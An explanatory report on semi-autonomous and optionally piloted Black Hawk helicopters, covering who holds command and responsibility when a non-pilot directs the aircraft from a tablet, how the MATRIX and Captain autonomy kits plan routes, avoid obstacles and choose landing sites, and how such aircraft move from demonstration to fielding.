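# Human control and command responsibility for semi-autonomous military aircraft

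## Pilots, operators and commanders: the basic terms

According to Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025), a sergeant first class in the US Army National Guard used a handheld tablet to direct a Black Hawk helicopter through resupply flights in Michigan in August 2025. The sergeant was not an aviator and had trained for less than an hour.

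The Black Hawk, or UH-60, is a utility helicopter that carries troops, cargo and casualties. FlightGlobal puts the US Army's fleet at roughly 2,300, and a conventional crew consists of two pilots and a crew chief. The Michigan aircraft did not need pilots because its maker, the Lockheed Martin subsidiary Sikorsky, had fitted it with computers, sensors, actuators and software that together can fly it. A retrofit autonomy kit is equipment of this kind added to an existing aircraft. The operator is the person who gives the aircraft its instructions and supervises it, whether or not that person trained as a pilot. Civil aviation uses the word more broadly. In *Frequently Used Terms*, a glossary from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, ICAO, an operator can be a company that runs flights.

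Aviation rules developed around a human pilot in command of a single aircraft, as Canada and Japan noted in *Automation and the Changing Role of the Pilot* (2022), a working paper for ICAO's assembly. Those rules are a poor fit for a sergeant controlling semi-autonomous aircraft from a tablet.

### What a pilot in command does

ICAO defines the pilot in command as the pilot whom the operator (here, the company or service) designates to be in command and charges with the safe conduct of the flight. US civil law, in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes that pilot directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and the final authority over it. It also lets the pilot break the flight rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires. Military rules are similar. The U.S. Air Force's *General Flight Rules* (2015), since replaced, gave the pilot in command final authority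 "regardless of rank", so a captain in command of an aircraft could overrule a colonel on board about how to operate it. According to Bordenave's *Aircraft Commander* (2024), Air Force guidance makes the aircraft commander responsible for the safe accomplishment of the mission, the operation of the aircraft, and the welfare of everyone aboard.

Crews commonly divide the work between a "pilot flying", who controls the flight path, and a "pilot monitoring", who watches the path and how the other pilot manages it. The pilot in command can take either role, so command was already separate from handling the controls before software was involved. Giving the controls to a computer does not by itself determine who is in command.

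The computer takes over handling completely. In March 2026 the US Army received a modified Black Hawk, the H-60Mx, for testing. According to FlightGlobal, it has fly-by-wire controls, in which computers send electrical commands to the actuators in place of mechanical linkages, and a flight computer that runs Sikorsky's Matrix autonomy software. Task & Purpose's *Army receives a new Black Hawk helicopter, pilot optional* reports that the software can also manage take-off and landing without a pilot.

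In navigation, the operator chooses where the aircraft goes and sometimes the pattern it flies once it arrives. The software turns those choices into headings, heights and speeds. In Michigan, for example, the sergeant had the helicopter fly racetrack circuits over Lake Huron while soldiers aboard dropped cargo by parachute.

Responsibility for detecting hazards is harder to assign. ICAO's term is "detect and avoid", the capability to see or sense traffic and other hazards and take appropriate action. In a crewed helicopter, the pilots and the crew chief do much of this by looking out. With nobody aboard, the aircraft relies on sensors and on software that can react only to what the sensors register. The operator may be too far away to help. Lockheed Martin says that the sergeant ran one resupply mission from a boat 70 nautical miles away. At that distance a person knows only what the tablet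 shows, so quite possibly nobody is looking for hazards that the sensors miss.

The software and the operator each take over part of a pilot's decision to abort. Software can abandon an approach under conditions its engineers specified in advance. The operator can also abort if the data link is working and something on the screen gives a reason to. But pilots also turn away because a landing site looks wrong, for example when the dust is thicker than forecast or people are standing where there should be none. Unless an engineer anticipated the case or the operator can see it, nobody makes that judgement. The same applies to the permission to break rules in an emergency, which assumes that a person is able to recognise the emergency.

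Removing the crew can also leave no one with the duty of care for people aboard. FlightGlobal mentions casualty evacuation under fire as a possible use for a completely uncrewed Black Hawk. Such a flight would carry an injured passenger with no crew to look after them.

Canada and Japan expected future pilots to need skill in managing systems and making decisions more than hand-eye coordination, but they also expected traditional aviation knowledge to remain critical when problems arise. The need for that knowledge complicates the case for non-pilot operators, who can learn very little of it in an hour with a tablet.

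### Remotely piloted, optionally piloted, semi-autonomous, autonomous

"Remotely piloted" and "optionally piloted" describe where the humans are, or could be, while "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" describe how much the software decides. The four labels are therefore not points on one scale, though people often use them that way.

A remotely piloted aircraft has no pilot aboard, and a pilot flies it from a station elsewhere. An optionally piloted aircraft can fly with a full crew, a reduced crew or nobody aboard. A National Academies glossary defines the term more narrowly, as a manned aircraft that a remote pilot can also control from outside. That definition fits a tablet-directed Black Hawk imperfectly, because the person outside need not be a pilot. When a reduced crew leaves one pilot aboard, that person is the obvious pilot in command, and the software acts more like a co-pilot. FlightGlobal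 suggests that Army pilots could become "mission managers", who oversee drones and other battlefield functions while automation handles more of the flying.

"Autonomous" has at least two conflicting definitions. Under ICAO's strict definition, an autonomous aircraft is an unmanned aircraft that does not allow a pilot to intervene in the management of the flight. ASTM International, a standards body quoted in *Autonomous Operations Basics*, instead defines an autonomous entity by its capability to work out a new course of action without a predefined plan, and its authority to do so.

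A simple drone that follows fixed waypoints with its radio switched off is autonomous under ICAO's definition, because nobody can intervene, but not under ASTM's, because it never works out anything new. If a helicopter can devise its own way around a storm while an operator can still recall it, ASTM's definition plausibly covers that behaviour, but ICAO's excludes the aircraft. Lockheed Martin calls its Black Hawk autonomous throughout its account of the Michigan flights, but the aircraft did not meet ICAO's definition because the sergeant could redirect it.

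"Semi-autonomous" is the more accurate word for such an aircraft because the software flies it, and may adapt how it flies, within a task that a person has set and can change. (US weapons policy gives the word a separate meaning, which concerns the selection of targets.) The person with the tablet tells the aircraft what to do, and the software does the flying. FlightGlobal reports that non-aviators have directed the aircraft in its autonomous mode. Task & Purpose lists tablet control and autonomous flight as two different modes, which can wrongly suggest that the tablet works like a remote joystick.

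### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when the system waits for a person's decision before it acts. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If the person does nothing, only the system with a human on the loop goes ahead with the action.

These terms apply to each function separately, so one person can be in, on and out of the loop during the same flight. An operator who picks a landing site and sends a helicopter there is in the loop for the destination, because the aircraft goes nowhere without that choice. The same operator is on the loop for the approach, which the software flies under supervision. The operator is out of the loop for the constant small corrections that hold a hover steady, and this is uncontroversial. Engineers call the whole job supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system,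 watching it and intervening, without steering it directly.

The paper that Canada and Japan gave to ICAO includes a proposed scale of six levels which tracks the same movement:

| Level | What the people do |
|---|---|
| 0, manual operation | The crew carries out every function |
| 1, assisted operation | The crew performs the function with automated support |
| 2, task reduction | The crew hands over specific tasks and concentrates on more critical ones |
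| 3, supervised automation | The crew monitors whether the outcome is safe and effective |
| 4, high automation | The crew trusts one or more systems to perform a function without supervision |
| 5, full autonomy | Nobody takes part, and probably nobody knows the conditions the system faces |

Level 3 is roughly what "on the loop" means. A flight can move beyond Level 3 without anyone deciding that it should. If the data connection between operator and aircraft fails (a lost link), the supervisor can no longer intervene, even though the aircraft and its software have not changed. A shortage of time can have much the same effect. When a helicopter is a few metres above the ground, its operator may have only a second or two to notice a problem, understand it and press something, and so has little practical ability to intervene.

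### Flying and choosing targets

Autonomy in flight and autonomy in choosing targets are independent. Either can be high while the other is low, as these invented examples show.

| | A person selects the target | Software selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| A person flies the aircraft | A pilot flies a helicopter by hand while a gunner aims at a vehicle that the gunner has identified | A pilot flies by hand and releases a munition that searches the ground below and picks which vehicle to strike |
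| Software flies the aircraft | An uncrewed helicopter finds its own route and fires only at the vehicle that its operator has marked | A munition circles over an area by itself and dives on the first radar that matches its stored signals |

An unarmed cargo helicopter fits neither category, because it selects no targets, even though its software may fly with great independence. A rule that a human must approve every target does not limit how freely flight software may choose a path, and a finding that the flight software is safe is not evidence of how well a weapon can tell a tank from a tractor. If a cargo helicopter kills someone, the natural starting point is the law and practice of accidents, and the debate about autonomous weapons is much less relevant than the word "autonomous" might suggest.

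### Four meanings of responsibility

If an uncrewed flight goes wrong and someone says that the sergeant or the commander was responsible, they could mean four different things.

It could mean that the person had a duty to keep the flight safe. This is the pilot in command's traditional duty, and it applies whether or not anything goes wrong. Canada's position in the ICAO paper is that a person must continue to hold this duty, however automated the flight, though "pilot" may no longer be the right name for that person. Part 108, a proposed US civil rule for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight, would instead move much of the burden to an organisation, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The organisation would take over the training of pilots, who would not need a traditional airman certificate. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the proposal as making an "operations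 supervisor" directly responsible for all the organisation's unmanned aircraft and the final authority on their safe operation, while a "flight coordinator" watches over the individual flight. The supervisor's role is described in nearly the same words as the pilot in command's in the old rule, though the supervisor may have no direct contact with the aircraft. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. As a civil rule, it would not govern an Army Black Hawk, but it shows that the safety duty can be assigned to a specific person outside the cockpit.

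A second meaning is authority over the mission, which is the power to decide whether a flight takes place, where it goes and how much risk to accept. The U.S. Army's *Flight Regulations* (2006), an old edition, separated this authority from the pilot's role by requiring acceptance of the mission, a briefing by an experienced pilot in command, and approval by the chain of command. A commander could therefore approve a flight without becoming its pilot. A pilot with no say over the wider operation could still break off an approach. The mission commander has authority over the conduct of a particular flight or group of flights, but job titles are a poor guide to who holds that authority. A 2010 revision of the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft System Flight Regulations* (2006) changed "mission commander" to "mission coordinator". The National Guard's *NG Supplement 1 to AR 95-1* (2018) records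 that the Army later merged those rules into its general flight regulations.

Liability is different because it arises only after harm. A liable party owes something for what happened, such as compensation, or faces a penalty for it. That party need not be the one who had the safety duty. A manufacturer or a state may have to pay for a death even though it had nobody at the controls. An operator can also be careless on many flights and owe no compensation because no one was hurt. Canada and Japan treated liability for autonomous civil flights as an open question, and asked who would be liable, where and against whom a claimant would file a claim, and whether existing insurance would be adequate.

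Command responsibility is a doctrine of criminal law that makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their effective control. It is much narrower than the authority and professional accountability that officers often mean when they say a commander is responsible for everything a unit does or fails to do. The doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, so it does not ordinarily cover an honest accident, and a helicopter does not count as a subordinate.

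### A hypothetical cargo flight

In a hypothetical case, a sergeant who is not a pilot uses a tablet to send an uncrewed Black Hawk, fitted with a retrofit autonomy kit, to deliver supplies. The helicopter carries no weapons or people. The sergeant selects a landing site that nobody has surveyed, and the software flies the approach. The helicopter strikes a cable running across the site and crashes, killing a bystander. The case is plausible because the Michigan exercise included a patient transfer at an unimproved landing site, with a soldier commanding the aircraft from inside it. The example does not specify whether the sensors could have detected the cable, whether the link was working, what the sergeant had learned about such sites, or who approved the flight.

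## How a retrofit kit turns an instruction into flight

The sergeant in the hypothetical cargo flight gives the helicopter one instruction, in effect "deliver this load there". To carry it out, the kit has to check that the trip is possible, choose a route, detect obstacles, move the flight controls and find ground that will hold a helicopter. Each stage relies on the output of earlier ones, so an early mistake, such as a wrong grid reference, can affect every later stage, including the landing, even if no component malfunctions.

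### Two kits for one helicopter

In Rotor & Wing's *Matrix*, a Sikorsky test pilot says the company's MATRIX kit consists of external sensors, high-performance computers, actuators, flight-control laws, path-planning algorithms and pilot interfaces. The version on the H-60Mx also has a mission manager and a software development kit that lets other companies add programs and sensors, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026). Sikorsky claims the H-60Mx is the first optionally piloted Black Hawk in the Army's fleet with full-authority fly-by-wire, according to Taylor's *Autonomy suite integrated on UH-60MX Black Hawk helicopter for U.S. Army* (2026). "Full authority" means that the computers can move the controls through their whole range, whereas many older stabilisation systems can only make small corrections to the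 pilot's inputs.

Near Earth Autonomy, a company in Pittsburgh, is developing a kit that converts the older UH-60L into the RUC-60. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy, Honeywell Advance Unmanned Black Hawk for Contested Logistics* describes how the companies involved divide the work. Near Earth's autonomy software, Captain, takes on the crew's role from cold start to shutdown. Honeywell provides the avionics, navigation and satellite communications. Moog provides the Genesys GRC 4000 autopilot and the hardware that moves the controls, and XP Services modifies the airframe.

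Sikorsky therefore replaced the helicopter's control system, whereas Near Earth put an existing autopilot beneath its own software. The difference matters most when a computer fails. Pilots in a full fly-by-wire aircraft depend on the computers even when they fly by hand, so the computers need enough redundancy to survive a fault. In an aircraft that keeps its mechanical linkages, a pilot can switch off the autopilot and fly by hand. It is not clear whether the finished RUC-60 will keep its mechanical linkages. Honeywell (2025) listed a compact fly-by-wire system among the products it was building on, but did not say that the helicopter would carry it.

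| | MATRIX on the H-60Mx | Captain on the RUC-60 |
|---|---|---|
| Original helicopter | UH-60M | UH-60L |
| Flight controls | Full-authority fly-by-wire | Four-axis autopilot with its own control hardware |
| Sensors named in public | Lidar and cameras, for MATRIX in general | Long-range lidar |
| Operator's equipment in demonstrations | Tablet, with earlier MATRIX aircraft | Ground control station |
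| Flight with nobody aboard | 2022, on an earlier UH-60A | Expected in late 2027 or 2028 |

### From the tablet to a route

A MATRIX operator can state a goal instead of entering a list of waypoints. The test pilot in Rotor & Wing describes the instruction as "take me to position X and do Y when we get there". The software returns a flight plan, which the operator can edit before take-off or in the air. Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a Marine Corps team used a tablet to direct a Black Hawk eight miles away to take off and bring a slung load to a landing zone near them.

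Most failures at this stage are human errors. Software can reject a destination in a lake or beyond the helicopter's range. But if the sergeant swaps two digits and picks a suitable field on the wrong side of a front line, only a person who knows where the load is supposed to go can catch the mistake.

The system then checks whether the flight is feasible, given the destination, load weight, fuel aboard, forecast and any airspace restrictions. The check should return a yes, a no or a changed plan. Near Earth Autonomy's *Responsive Uncrewed Capability (RUC-60)* lists mission, vehicle and contingency management among Captain's functions but does not describe the calculations. The Sikorsky test pilot writes that the MATRIX algorithms are meant to capture the aircraft's performance and limitations, which such a check needs.

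Whoever writes the software, fuel has to cover the outward flight, the delivery, the flight home and a reserve. Weight is harder to check, because a helicopter needs more power to hover than to cruise at moderate speed, and its engines and rotor both perform worse in hot, thin air. A helicopter that leaves a cool valley easily may be too heavy to land on a hot ridge. AIN's *Near Earth Autonomy’s RUC-60 Black Hawk Avoids Obstacles in Autonomous Test* (2026) gives the RUC-60's intended capacity as up to 8,000 pounds, while Near Earth Autonomy's *Optionally Piloted Black Hawk UH-60L* gives a target of up to 5,000 pounds per load. Neither figure can hold for every altitude and temperature. The check also depends on the weight entered. If a soldier enters 5,000 pounds for a pallet that weighs 8,000, the plan passes, and the error may go unnoticed until the helicopter struggles to lift the load.

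Route planning turns the approved task into a path with heights and speeds. It uses stored data on terrain, obstacles, threats and closed airspace, any of which can be out of date. For comparison, when a restricted area appeared during a test flight of Airbus's MQ-72C helicopter, the onboard software worked out a way round it, according to TechRadar's *Autonomously commanded from up to 70 miles away*. But someone has to tell the aircraft that the restriction exists. A helicopter that has lost its link will keep planning with its old map, which won't show a mast built last week, so the route is provisional until the sensors have checked it.

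### Building a map in flight

*On-board, computerized landing zone evaluation system for aircraft* (Chamberlain, Cover and colleagues, 2018), a Near Earth patent, gives the most detailed public description of this step. It describes what the company had designed by 2016 and may not match what Captain uses now.

The computer first estimates the helicopter's position and orientation from satellite navigation, inertial sensors, lidar and cameras. Lidar fires laser light and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. The computer uses the position estimate to place each reflection as a point on a three-dimensional map, then groups the points into objects. A group that follows a shallow sagging curve is probably a cable. The computer also divides the surrounding space into cells and records, for each cell, the likelihood that something occupies it and the distance and direction to the nearest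 obstacle. The flight planner uses these cells to correct the path. Motors can aim the sensors along the planned route so that the map fills in where the helicopter is about to go.

A working lidar can still produce a wrong map if the heading estimate is off. An error of half a degree shifts a tree one kilometre away by almost nine metres on the map. Dust and snow cause stray reflections, which Chamberlain and colleagues have the software filter out. But a thin wire also returns only a few scattered points, so a filter strict enough to remove the dust could remove the wire too.

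Avoiding other aircraft requires a separate method. Near Earth lists "detect and avoid" among the RUC-60's functions, and the U.S. Air Force's *Developer, AF aerial systems conduct flight test together* describes a test of the company's traffic avoidance system on a small drone. That system detected aircraft that broadcast their position by radio, so it would miss any aircraft flying with its transmitter off, which is common in war.

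Sikorsky has given less detail. AIN (2022) reported that MATRIX uses lidar, cameras and other onboard sensors with proprietary hardware and software.

### The RUC-60 flights of 19 November 2026

Near Earth tested much of this chain on 19 November 2026 at Tullahoma, Tennessee. The company is the source for this account of the test. AIN drew on its announcement, its video and an interview with its chief strategy officer, Samuel Dinnar. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) drew on the announcement. Dinnar said Near Earth ran the event independently of the Army, which funds the kit.

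For these flights the company added a long-range lidar so the helicopter could detect obstacles sooner and change course. Graphics in the video show a line of trees as white lidar points, a blocked path in red and a path that climbs over the trees in green. The RUC-60 also followed the terrain 300 feet above the ground, took off and landed by itself, and checked unprepared landing sites for slopes and other hazards. Operators at ground control stations planned and launched each mission, and ordered the helicopter to hold position from more than 45 nautical miles away.

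Two safety pilots were aboard and kept in touch with air traffic control. Dinnar told AIN that they never needed to intervene during several flights. That is encouraging, but its significance depends on how difficult the flights were, and neither article gives the helicopter's speed, the number of obstacles or how close it came to them. Near Earth also cites 11,000 autonomous flights totalling 3,000 hours. Those flights averaged about 16 minutes and were spread over 60 types of aircraft, so they are weak evidence about a loaded Black Hawk on a long delivery.

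In Sikorsky's best-known demonstration, a Black Hawk with MATRIX flew for 30 minutes at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody aboard, according to Lockheed Martin's *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited* (2022). It replanned its route around city buildings that existed only in a simulation, which also supplied the sensor data. Captain, by contrast, flew past real trees, but with a crew ready to take over.

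### Why sensor range limits speed

A helicopter that detects an obstacle needs room to react. The distance it needs in order to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it begins to slow, and a is its deceleration. The delay covers the time to recognise the obstacle, choose a response and move the controls. Take a speed of 60 m/s (about 117 knots), a delay of 2 seconds and braking at 2 m/s². These inputs are illustrative and do not describe either kit.

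d = 60 × 2 + 60²/(2 × 2) = 120 + 900 = 1,020 m

So a helicopter at that speed has to detect the obstacle more than 1,020 metres away to stop short of it. Most of that distance comes from the squared term, so at half the speed the helicopter needs only 285 metres.

The same formula gives the highest speed from which a helicopter can stop within a sensor range R:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2aR)

With the same delay and braking, a range of 300 metres allows about 31 m/s. The safe speed depends on how far away the sensor can reliably detect the hardest obstacle to see on the route. Chamberlain and colleagues mention lidar with a range of up to several kilometres, but explain that large trees show up early in an approach and small objects only later, when the data are better. If a cable becomes visible at 300 metres, the limit is 31 m/s, even if the lidar can detect a hillside from much farther away.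 Ryan gives no range for the lidar on the RUC-60, so outsiders cannot work out a safe speed for it.

Climbing over an obstacle or turning away from it is often better than stopping. Suppose, again for illustration, that a helicopter flying at 60 m/s must gain 30 metres to clear a row of trees and climbs at 5 m/s. The climb takes 6 seconds and the delay adds 2, so the helicopter covers 480 metres, less than half its stopping distance. But both manoeuvres need clear air, and there may be none in a narrow valley or under low cloud. The helicopter would then have to stop, so it is reasonable to set its speed by its stopping distance.

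The formula also shows why obstacle avoidance has to run on the aircraft. If a distant operator needed 10 seconds to notice a warning, understand it and respond, the stopping distance would rise to 1,500 metres.

### From a path to moving blades

The flight-control software turns the corrected path into four streams of commands. Pitch and roll commands tilt the rotor, which moves the helicopter forwards, backwards and sideways. Yaw commands turn the nose. Collective commands change the angle of all the main blades together, which raises or lowers the lift. AIN's *Black Hawk Helicopters Get 4th Axis Autopilot Upgrade* (2025) notes that two-axis and three-axis autopilots, which leave the collective to the pilot, are common in helicopters. Those are enough to help a pilot cruise, but a helicopter that takes off, hovers and lands by itself also needs automatic control of lift.

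On the RUC-60, Moog's autopilot does this work. According to ASDNews (2026), it steadies the helicopter in every phase of flight, can return it to a near-level attitude, guards against flying too fast or too slowly, and can take off, hover and land automatically. Captain can therefore specify a path while the autopilot makes the constant small corrections. On the H-60Mx, the fly-by-wire computers do the equivalent job.

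Actuators turn the electrical commands into movement. AeroExpo's catalogue entry for a sister model, the GRC 3000, describes redundant flight computers and parallel actuators. Parallel actuators move the same linkage as the pilot's controls, so a pilot aboard can feel what the autopilot is doing. The GRC 4000 may well share this design, but the entry covers only the 3000.

An actuator can jam or lose hydraulic pressure. A false reading of the helicopter's attitude is more troublesome, because the computers, though working correctly, will compensate for a tilt that does not exist. Redundant computers protect against the failure of one computer but help much less if they all run the same flawed code.

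AIN (2026) reported in July that the US civil regulator had approved the GRC 4000 on the UH-60A and A+, with the UH-60L to follow. That approval covers the autopilot and is not evidence of how well Captain, the layer above it, chooses the path.

### Choosing the ground

As the helicopter nears its destination, the landing software uses the lidar map, the camera images and the helicopter's size to search for a landing spot, and returns a suitable one or none. The method Chamberlain and colleagues describe fits many small flat surfaces to the map and discards those that are steep or rough. It rules out ground with objects on it and looks for neighbouring flat patches big enough for the helicopter, taking into account which way it could face. It also compares successive scans to detect moving objects and predict where they will be next.

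The software starts with several candidate spots spread over the area. As the helicopter gets closer, the scans show more detail. If they reveal a small obstacle at the chosen spot, the software usually shifts to a nearby spot rather than a distant one. It can also limit its choice to spots the helicopter can still reach.

Shape alone does not show whether a surface will bear weight, since a pond and the roof of a derelict barn are both flat. Chamberlain and colleagues therefore add colour and infrared images, and treat missing lidar reflections as a possible sign of water. They expect to detect standing water from a distance, but mud perhaps only from close by.

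In the hypothetical crash, the outcome would depend on when enough laser points landed on the cable. A few points at 400 metres might look like noise, and if they formed a clear curve only at 40 metres, a heavy helicopter that was already descending might not be able to avoid the cable.

Sikorsky also lists site selection among MATRIX's functions, and military pilots have used its simulator to try assisted landings in brownout, the cloud of dust a rotor throws up near dry ground. Jamison reports in *Airbus, Shield AI, L3Harris, Parry Labs Complete Autonomous H145 Test* that Airbus's H145 helicopter detected obstructions in a landing zone and diverted to other sites.

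Troops on the ground guide helicopter crews by radio and with coloured smoke, infrared strobes and hand signals, according to FlightGlobal, which lists responding to this guidance among the problems that Sikorsky and Near Earth still have to solve. The method in the patent treats a soldier waving a helicopter away as a moving object. The software may avoid landing on the soldier but still, for example, land 30 metres away in a minefield that the soldier was trying to warn it about.

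At touchdown, the kit uses height, slope and sideways drift to reduce lift gradually until the ground carries the helicopter's weight. If the helicopter drifts sideways, a wheel can catch and tip it over. Dust is thickest in the last few metres, when the sensors have the least time to recover. A helicopter with a slung load does not need to land. It hovers, lowers the load to the ground and releases it. If it releases the load too early, the cargo falls.

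### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

In Autonomy Global's *Near Earth Autonomy and Team Fly Uncrewed Logistics Black Hawks* (2026), a company release, Near Earth calls Captain a "deterministic architecture". Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, so an engineer can replay a failure exactly. The label does not by itself show that Captain contains no machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, though people often treat the two as opposites. A neural network can also give identical answers every time once its training has ended and its settings are fixed.

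Most of the method in the 2018 patent is conventional. It fits geometric planes by least squares, aligns successive scans, clusters points and applies rules about clearance. Chamberlain and colleagues describe one optional use of machine learning, a classifier that labels each point on the map as landable or not. Near Earth's release and product pages do not disclose whether the RUC-60 includes the classifier.

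The Sikorsky test pilot describes control laws, path-planning algorithms and heuristics, and does not mention machine learning. His article predates the first MATRIX flights on a fly-by-wire Black Hawk, so it cannot show what software the H-60Mx runs today. The autopilot layer is the easiest to judge, because holding a height, a heading or a hover is ordinary feedback control, which engineers did for decades without machine learning.

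Failures are easier to predict with a fixed slope limit than with a trained classifier, because engineers can read the limit and test slopes on either side of it. A classifier learns the boundary between firm soil and mud from training examples, and it may confidently mislabel a surface that was missing from them. A separate monitor with simple, verified rules can override some of those mistakes (engineers call this run-time assurance), but only if the monitor has an independent way to detect the danger.

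### Lost links and broken parts

When the link fails, the aircraft follows rules that people chose before take-off. It can continue, hold, turn back or land somewhere safe, and no choice is right for every mission. Turning back makes sense on a training range. In combat, continuing may get ammunition to a unit that badly needs it, but it may also take the ammunition to a site the unit has just abandoned.

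Near Earth claims on its product pages that Captain can fly safely and avoid hazards without an onboard crew, a remote pilot or a continuous data link. A silent link is therefore meant to be a normal condition for the RUC-60, and Captain is designed to keep flying. The company does not say on those pages when the helicopter would abandon a delivery.

With MATRIX, the link carries tasks rather than control movements. Lockheed Martin's *Command an Autonomous Black Hawk Helicopter from 300 Miles Away* (2024) describes a non-pilot executive in Washington using a tablet to send a Black Hawk in Connecticut around a circuit. A dropped connection therefore need not disturb the flight, but Lockheed Martin's account does not include a rule for what the helicopter would do after losing it.

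Hold commands of the kind Near Earth tested need an expiry, either a time or a fuel level, in case the link fails during the hold. Without one, software that followed the last order literally would keep the helicopter in place until its fuel ran low. Someone also has to decide in advance whether the helicopter resumes the delivery or goes home when the hold expires.

Jamming satellite navigation removes the aircraft's source of absolute position. Inertial sensors, which track movement from accelerations and rotations, can fill the gap for a while, and Honeywell also supplies alternative navigation for the RUC-60. But inertial estimates drift. For illustration, an undetected speed error of 0.5 m/s would put the position estimate 300 metres off after ten minutes. The helicopter could still avoid trees, because lidar measures their position relative to the aircraft, but it could land in the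 wrong field. Spoofing, in which an enemy transmits false navigation signals, can be worse than jamming because the system may not detect that anything is wrong.

Sensor failures also differ in how easy they are to detect. If the lidar stops completely, the software can slow down, climb, rely on radar or cameras, or divert to a surveyed site. A dirty lens that halves the lidar's range while the data still look normal is harder to catch, and the helicopter would then be flying too fast according to the stopping-distance formula. Chamberlain and colleagues partly address this problem with a system that records how much data of each quality it has gathered for a place, so it can distinguish "no obstacle here" from "not enough data yet".

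The Black Hawk has two engines. If one fails, the other may keep the helicopter flying forwards but be too weak to hover with a heavy load. The software might then have to land with some forward speed, or drop a slung load on whatever is underneath. If both fail, the helicopter has to autorotate, which means descending so that the air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning, then using the energy stored in the rotor to soften the landing. The Sikorsky test pilot writes that MATRIX could recalculate the best place to land several times a second and complete the landing, and that his team had tested this successfully in high-fidelity simulation. That is promising, but a real autorotation allows only one attempt at timing the last pull on the collective.

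The MATRIX programme aimed to cut the loss rate of unmanned aircraft from about one per 1,000 flight hours to one per 100,000, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Unveils MATRIX Technology to Advance VTOL Autonomy* (2013). The company's *When Autonomy Flies the Mission* (2026) reports more than 1,000 flight hours with MATRIX by April 2026. Even without a single loss, those hours would be far too few to show that the programme had reached its goal.

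### Who can take over

The optionally piloted Black Hawk at Fort Campbell had a cockpit switch that a pilot turned from two to zero before leaving the aircraft. The lead test pilot said crews would be able to change between piloted and autonomous flight at any point in a mission. The meaning of "taking over" therefore depends on who is aboard.

| Mode | Who can fly by hand | Who can abort | After a lost link |
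|---|---|---|---|
| Full crew | Either pilot | The pilots or the software | The pilots keep control |
| Reduced crew | The one pilot | The pilot or the software, and a remote operator if the mission has one | The pilot keeps control; if the pilot is incapacitated, only the software remains |
| Nobody aboard | Nobody | The operator, by sending a new instruction, or the software | Only the software can abort |

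Even with pilots aboard, control is less simple than it appears in the table. The test pilot in Rotor & Wing promises that the pilot in command will always have the final say before the system shuts down anything critical. He also imagines a safeguard that compares the pilot's inputs with the surroundings and, in extreme cases, refuses them, depending on the level of autonomy the pilot selected. This could stop a disoriented pilot from flying into a hillside, but it could also block a pilot from swerving to miss a cable that the sensors have not detected.

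With nobody aboard, an abort from the tablet requests a different plan, such as a hold, a diversion or a return, which the same software must carry out. If that software is at fault, the operator has no other way to control the aircraft. The promise that a human will have the final say also becomes difficult to keep. If a warning suggests an engine fire and the emergency procedure is to shut the engine down, either a sergeant with less than an hour's training confirms the shutdown from a boat many miles away, or the software does it without asking anyone.

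## How armed forces develop, test and field these aircraft

One of the US Army's Black Hawks, the H-60Mx, can now fly without a crew, and the Army wants a kit that would work on the rest. Going from that one helicopter to a fleet requires several kinds of test, and announcements often don't distinguish between them.

A company demonstration shows that an aircraft can do something at least once, in conditions the company chose. In a developmental test, engineers and test pilots look for the aircraft's limits, repeating each condition and comparing the results with a specification. In an operational test, ordinary troops use the aircraft in realistic conditions, including bad weather and an opponent who interferes, and the service learns whether they can do their job with it. A fielded capability is one a unit can use routinely, with its own trained people, spare parts and approvals, and without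 the manufacturer's engineers standing by.

A demonstration that involves soldiers is still not an operational test. In the Michigan exercise, a sergeant directed real deliveries, but Sikorsky owned the helicopter, and one soldier's success is weak evidence of how well many others would manage at night in the rain.

### From ALIAS to the H-60Mx

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, announced the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System, or ALIAS, in 2014. The program's original aim was to help pilots. The U.S. Army describes a removable kit for existing aircraft that would make flying simpler and safer and let the crew concentrate on the mission. The Army credits MATRIX to DARPA's collaboration with Sikorsky, but Sikorsky had unveiled MATRIX in 2013, so DARPA's money probably did more to mature the technology than to create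 it.

The Fort Campbell flight, the first with nobody aboard, took place on 5 February 2022. DARPA's *ALIAS equipped Black Hawk helicopter completes first uninhabited flight* (2022) records a second uninhabited flight two days later. DARPA (2026) claims that the 2022 flight proved the system could handle an entire mission, from pre-flight checks to landing, and respond to simulated failures. Two flights can prove that such a mission is possible but are too few to show how often it would succeed.

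Later that year, at an Army experiment called Project Convergence 2022, Sikorsky and DARPA first showed that a person could fly the Black Hawk by entering high-level goals on a tablet, according to Shephard's *Sikorsky given DARPA fund to install autonomy on US Army Black Hawk*. Defense Daily's *Army To Fly Autonomy-Enabled Black Hawk At Next Project Convergence* reported that the Army wanted to use such events to refine its requirements for using the technology on new types of helicopter.

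After further demonstrations for military and Pentagon staff in July 2024, DARPA gave Sikorsky $6 million to install the system on the Army's experimental fly-by-wire UH-60M. Lockheed Martin (2024) said the modified aircraft would let the Army's research and development command, DEVCOM, test everything from single-pilot flight to flight with nobody aboard. DARPA handed the programme over to the Army with that aircraft, the H-60Mx, on 20 March 2026.

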